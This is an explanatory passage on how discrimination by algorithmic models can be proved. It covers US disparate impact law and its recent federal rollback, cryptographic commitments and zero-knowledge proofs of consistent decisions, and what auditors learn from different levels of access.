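In masking, a prejudiced developer or employer uses a neutral-looking model to hide intentional discrimination. Suppose the company that built the hospital's model left out the records of a clinic that treats many patients in group B. It might have wanted the model to work badly for them, or it might have found the records too expensive to clean. Either way, the model would miss 10% of urgent patients in group A and 20% in group B, so nobody could determine the company's reason by testing the model. The evidence would be in messages, meeting notes and the alternatives that the developers rejected.

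A user can also discriminate with a model that works equally well for everyone. If a manager told nurses to ignore flags for patients in B, tests of the model would not reveal it, but the hospital's records of flags and waiting times would show that flagged patients in B waited longer than other flagged patients. Similarly, a developer can test how well a chatbot resists requests for help with a crime, but needs records of use to find out whether anyone has made such requests.

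Neglect is a different case, in which the company decides to leave a gap that nobody wanted. It might learn that its model misses twice the share of urgent patients in B and do nothing because a fix would cost money. To prove neglect, an investigator needs dated records of what the company knew and what it could have done.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of intended failure, because the company designed their engine software to defeat official emissions tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found far more pollution than the official tests had. Their measurements did not establish that anyone had intended the gap. Volkswagen admitted the intent in 2015, under pressure from regulators.

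### What plaintiffs have to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In a disparate treatment case, workers must prove that the employer acted because of a trait such as race or sex. Employers rarely admit this, so courts infer it from circumstances such as a suspicious rule change or better treatment of similar workers in another group.

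*Griggs v. Duke Power* shows how hard it can be to prove intent. The company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court still found no intent to discriminate. The workers won in the Supreme Court because of the effect of the company's requirements.

Proof that a company knew about a gap is usually not enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave veterans, almost all of them men, priority for government jobs. Legislators knew the law would hurt women, but the Court required proof that they acted because of that harm, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but Title VII's ban on disparate treatment also concerns the reason for a decision. A company that neglects a known gap may therefore have a good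 defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. By contrast, in a negligence case about safety, proof that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can be the strongest part of the claim.

Workers can win a disparate impact case without proving that the bias was deliberate, which is a great advantage in cases of masking. Under a 1991 amendment to Title VII, such a case has three steps. The workers must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

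### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and existing court settlements. That December the Justice Department issued a rule that effectively ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

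The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further in June 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, it concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. Three days later, as the lawyers de Kervor and Levine note, the office concluded in a second opinion that the federal law against credit discrimination does not authorise disparate impact claims.

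Other agencies have followed. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to restore it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes one of their lawyers as saying that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in "new and disguised ways", in financial products that use AI.

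The government mainly argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the numbers. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

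A group of former EEOC leaders replied on 1 July 2026, according to a law firm's alert, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not require a motive. They add that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the law pushes employers to decide by race. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers.

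*Ricci* supports both sides, because it shows that fear of a lawsuit can lead an employer to act on race, but New Haven lost, so existing law already punished that reaction. One city's case also can't show how common the reaction is. The government's worry applies to machine learning to some extent, because a developer who has to close a gap between groups may do so by making results worse for the better-off group. But developers can often narrow gaps without treating anyone differently by race, for instance by choosing a better label for the model to predict.

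The office's opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections. *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (Clark Hill, 2026) describes New Jersey's disparate impact rules, which cover automated decision tools. The 2025 order also told the U.S. attorney general to look for grounds to challenge such state laws.

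### How the retreat changes the evidence that matters

If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, workers would need more evidence, and different evidence, to win a disparate impact case.

| Evidence | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact under the 1991 amendment | Disparate impact as the office reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap between groups | A clue, but rarely enough | Required, with proof of the practice that caused it | Required, with proof of the practice that caused it |
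| The employer's reason | Matters if it seems to be an excuse | The employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary | A rational link to a valid business purpose is enough |
| A better alternative | Can suggest that the reason is an excuse | Needed only if the employer justifies the practice | Always needed, and must be equally effective |
| Records of motives | Often decisive | Not needed | Not formally needed, but the purpose is to find likely intent |

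Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, and 60% of those hired do well in the job. Under the office's reading, rejected women would have to identify another method that narrows the gap while at least 60% of those hired still do well. The office counts cost as part of effectiveness, so the employer could object that the other method is more expensive. Applicants would probably need the employer's data to build and test an alternative, while the employer could train several models and compare them.

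The tool's purpose would also matter more. For example, if the developer of the care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied said its purpose was to find expensive patients, predicting illness would count as less effective. Records from before the dispute would help show whether that was really the purpose.

Employers would also have less reason to look for gaps. Finding and fixing them can reduce legal risk when a company expects to be liable for discriminatory effects, but a company may prefer not to measure them if it expects to be liable only for intent. The retreat from liability for effects therefore makes private motives more important as evidence and gives employers less reason to collect statistics that outsiders could use.

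### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) proposes a way for an organisation to create reliable evidence as it makes decisions, without publishing its software or people's private data. The organisation would use this evidence to prove what the paper calls procedural regularity, meaning that it applied the same rule to everyone and did not design the rule to disadvantage a particular person.

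First, the organisation fixes its rule and publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to it, which is a short string of characters computed from the file that contains the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from this string. The organisation also gets a digital key that it can later use to prove which file it committed to. It cannot feasibly find a different file and key that match the string. If the hospital published a commitment to its model on 1 January, it could not later pass off another model as the one it had then.

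Next, the hospital applies the model to a patient. It makes three commitments:

- A is the commitment to the model.
- B is the commitment to the patient's record.
- C is the commitment to the decision.

The hospital then has to prove that the model in A, applied to the record in B, gives the decision in C. Opening all three envelopes would reveal the company's model and the patient's illness, so the hospital uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

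A simple example shows how this is possible. You have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, and you want to prove that they differ. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is:

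(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red. For software, the prover turns each step of a calculation into equations and proves that they all hold, without revealing the secret numbers in them.

Finally, if a patient complains, a court can order the hospital to open the envelopes and can check that their contents match what the hospital published. In the meantime, anyone can see whether the hospital used the same commitment A for every patient.

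Some decisions involve chance, such as the US lottery that awards about 50,000 visas a year. Even if the government published the lottery's code, applicants could not be sure that the draw was honest. Kroll and colleagues propose computing every random number from one starting value, the seed. Several parties would contribute to the seed so that none of them could control it alone. An overseer could then repeat the draw and check that it produced the same winners.

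These methods prove that the same rule was applied to everyone, but not that the rule was fair. The program at St George's, which copied the staff's prejudice, could have passed such a check. Colorado could have proved that it applied its 900 incorrect rules consistently. Committing to a rule before knowing who will apply makes it hard to target an individual, but a prejudiced developer already knows which groups will apply. The proof also covers only the calculation, so it remains valid even if a record is false or a nurse ignores the flag.

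The main benefit in a case of masking is that the evidence survives, so a company could not replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after someone sued. The company could refuse to open the envelope, but Kroll and colleagues point out that a court could then assume the contents would hurt its case.

### Proofs of fairness

Kroll and colleagues suggested extending the proofs to properties of the rule. For example, a proof could show that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. Such a proof would rule out direct use of gender, but not the use of a proxy for it. Later researchers have tried to prove broader claims.

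"FairProof" (2024), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, gives each person a certificate that the model would make the same decision about anyone sufficiently similar to them, whatever that person's race or sex, and states how similar that person must be. "OATH" (2024), by Olive Franzese and colleagues, lets a company prove that it treated groups similarly in the decisions it made. An auditor checks only a sample of those decisions, which reduces the computation needed. For neural networks, OATH was 1,343 times faster than earlier work.

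"FairZK" (2025), by Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, calculates a limit on a model's unfairness without checking individual decisions. It uses the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, and summary facts about the data. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, whereas earlier methods could handle only hundreds or thousands. The computation may now be practical for a model that sorts patients or loan applications, but large language models have billions of parameters. The calculated limit can also overstate a model's unfairness, so a fair model might not get a good result.

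A company still has to choose which kind of fairness to prove. A proof based only on decisions could compare how often the hospital's model flags patients in each group. Comparing miss rates would also require knowing which patients were truly urgent, and the hospital's doctors may have failed to recognise some of them. Cryptography also doesn't make a small sample more informative. A valid proof that the retrained model caught 18 of 20 urgent patients in group B would leave as much statistical uncertainty as an accurate spreadsheet showing the same result.

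Such a proof can be more convincing if the company commits to its model before inspectors choose test cases that the company has never seen. The company would then prove its results on those cases without revealing the model. This would answer Lopez-Paz and colleagues' question about who collected the examples and remove much of the company's control over the test.

### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

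An auditor without such proofs has to rely on whatever access the company gives. Kroll and colleagues call black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, the least powerful way to check a system. In "Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors need access to a model's internal workings and to information about how the company developed and used it.

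| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Gaps between groups on the auditor's cases; the effect of changing one attribute | Why a gap exists; whether the company uses the same model on real people |
| Code, parameters and training data | Causes such as missing data or a poor label; whether an alternative model would do better | What the developers intended; how staff use the model |
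| Documents and interviews | Who made each choice, what they knew and which alternatives they rejected | How the model behaves; whether the account is complete and honest |
| Records of use | What decisions people received and when staff overruled the model | Why staff acted as they did |

Queries are often enough to start a disparate impact case, because a large gap between groups needs an explanation whatever its cause. They provide much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 random inputs has only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. An auditor with internal access may be able to work out which inputs are likely to cause failures and test those.

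Auditors with internal access can also test a company's excuse. If the company blamed a shortage of data for the gap in group B, auditors could check whether it had more records and retrain the model with them. A smaller gap would show that the company could have done better, but auditors would need documents to show that it intended the gap. Documents are most useful if people wrote them before anyone complained.

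Neglect is the easiest of the three wrongs to prepare for, because the important facts are what a company knew and when. A regulator could require the hospital's supplier to calculate each group's miss rate every month and publish a commitment to the result. The figures could stay private unless someone sued. The court could then open the commitments and see in which month the company first recorded the gap.
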